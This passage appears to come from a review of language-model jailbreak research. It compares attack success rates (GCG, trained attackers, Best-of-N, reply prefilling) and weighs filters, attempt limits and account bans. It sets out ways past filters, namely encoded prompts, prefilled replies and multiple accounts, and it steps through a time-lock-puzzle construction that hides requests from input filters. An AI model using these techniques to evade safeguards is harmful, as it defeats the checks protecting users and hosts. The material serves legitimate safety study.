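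A much larger survey ranks gradient-found text higher. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They rank GCG among the most effective, along with role play and prompt injection. But they took their prompts from two public datasets and ran no search on any of the 32 models, so their result is about transfer. It suggests that some strings found by gradients work on many models, but doesn't show how well white-box search would work on these ones. The ranking is also relative, so a technique can place near the top and still fail on most requests.

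Attacks in fluent language seem to transfer better between models. Limbach and colleagues trained one attacker on the open Qwen2.5-32B and another directly on GLM-5.3-Flash, a reasoning model available through a paid service. They gave each attacker 128 attempts per request on the GLM model. By the judge's count, the attacker trained on Qwen succeeded on 92.5% of requests and the one trained on GLM on 85.0%. The researchers suspect that training on Qwen worked better because Qwen resisted less, which gave the attacker more successes to learn from. Transfer worked worse between models that differed greatly in robustness.

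Training on an open model also saves queries to the hosted one. In the usual configuration, the attacker learns from 15,360 prompts in each of six rounds, about 92,000 in all. If this training is done on a private copy of Qwen, the hosted model receives only the final attempts.

### Filters, limits and bans

A company that hosts a model can add safeguards such as a filter, usually a smaller model that screens prompts, replies or both. When Limbach and colleagues added a filter called PolyGuard to Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate dropped from 83% to 22%, Best-of-N's from 50% to 10%, and the trained attacker's from 87% to 55%. They could not run GCG against the combined system because the filter blocks the gradients. Someone with a copy of the weights could still use GCG by running the model without the filter.

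The GLM service also had an undisclosed filter, which rejected some requests during the experiments. Two older black-box methods succeeded on 22.5% and 27.5% of requests in 128 attempts each, far below the trained attackers. One of the researchers read a sample of the replies the judge had counted as successes and found some harmless. Corrected for this, the estimated success rate of the attacker trained on GLM itself was still high.

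Hosts can also close an attacker's account. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues during their preliminary experiments, although they had a research grant for this kind of testing. For similar reasons, the researchers then decided not to attack Anthropic's models. Published success rates may therefore come disproportionately from services that let attacks continue, which would make hosted models in general look easier to attack than they are.

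A limit of 100 attempts per request would have blocked many of the successes that Hughes and colleagues had with Best-of-N in 2024, especially on the Gemini models. An attacker with several accounts could get around such a limit, and some recent attacks need few attempts. For example, the trained attacker needed 11 replies per request in the comparison at a 30% success rate.

The host also decides how much of the conversation a customer controls. Anyone with the weights can write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue. Li, Zhen and colleagues found that this raised attack success rates by roughly 35 to 41 percentage points, while adding similar text to the end of the user's message raised them by only 3 to 5. With Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, starting the reply raised the success rate from 0.6% to 96.5%. Some commercial services let customers start the reply too, which removes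 part of the protection that hosting provides.

### What external filters can't guarantee

Filters block some harmless text and let some harmful text through, and quick filters miss a good deal. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two published filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them, and the smaller ShieldGemma let through 79%. When the researchers encoded the prompts so that a reader had to decode them first, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88%. When unencoded prompts passed the first check, 59% to 90% of the replies also passed a second check. The paper doesn't establish how many of those replies were harmful, so the second check may have been right to pass some of them.

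Ball and colleagues prove that for some models no fast input filter can work, though better filters would presumably catch more. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation.

1. Take any program that writes varied, harmless prompts. It makes many random choices, such as which topic or word comes next.
2. Replace its random numbers with a puzzle that hides a forbidden request. To anyone without time to solve the puzzle, it looks exactly like random numbers, so the prompts look as harmless as before.
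3. A model built for the purpose works back from the prompt to the numbers, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle. If it could still tell these prompts from ordinary ones, it could also tell the puzzle from random numbers, which the cryptographic assumption rules out.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist without a secret agreement between the user and the model. It doesn't show that any current model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues consider existence enough for their purpose, because a regulator who can't inspect a model's weights needs a filter that works for every model. They also prove a version for filters that may reword a prompt, assuming a hidden watermark can survive the rewording.

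Their theorem on output filters holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model. It assumes that the harm in a reply is very hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who wants one exact, known sentence, since a filter can search the reply for it.

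Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no external filter is safe for every possible model, which is narrower than their conclusion that external filters can't achieve safety. The result for input filters also depends on the filter being much faster than the model. A host could avoid that condition by giving the filter about as much computation as the model, which would roughly double the computation for every reply.
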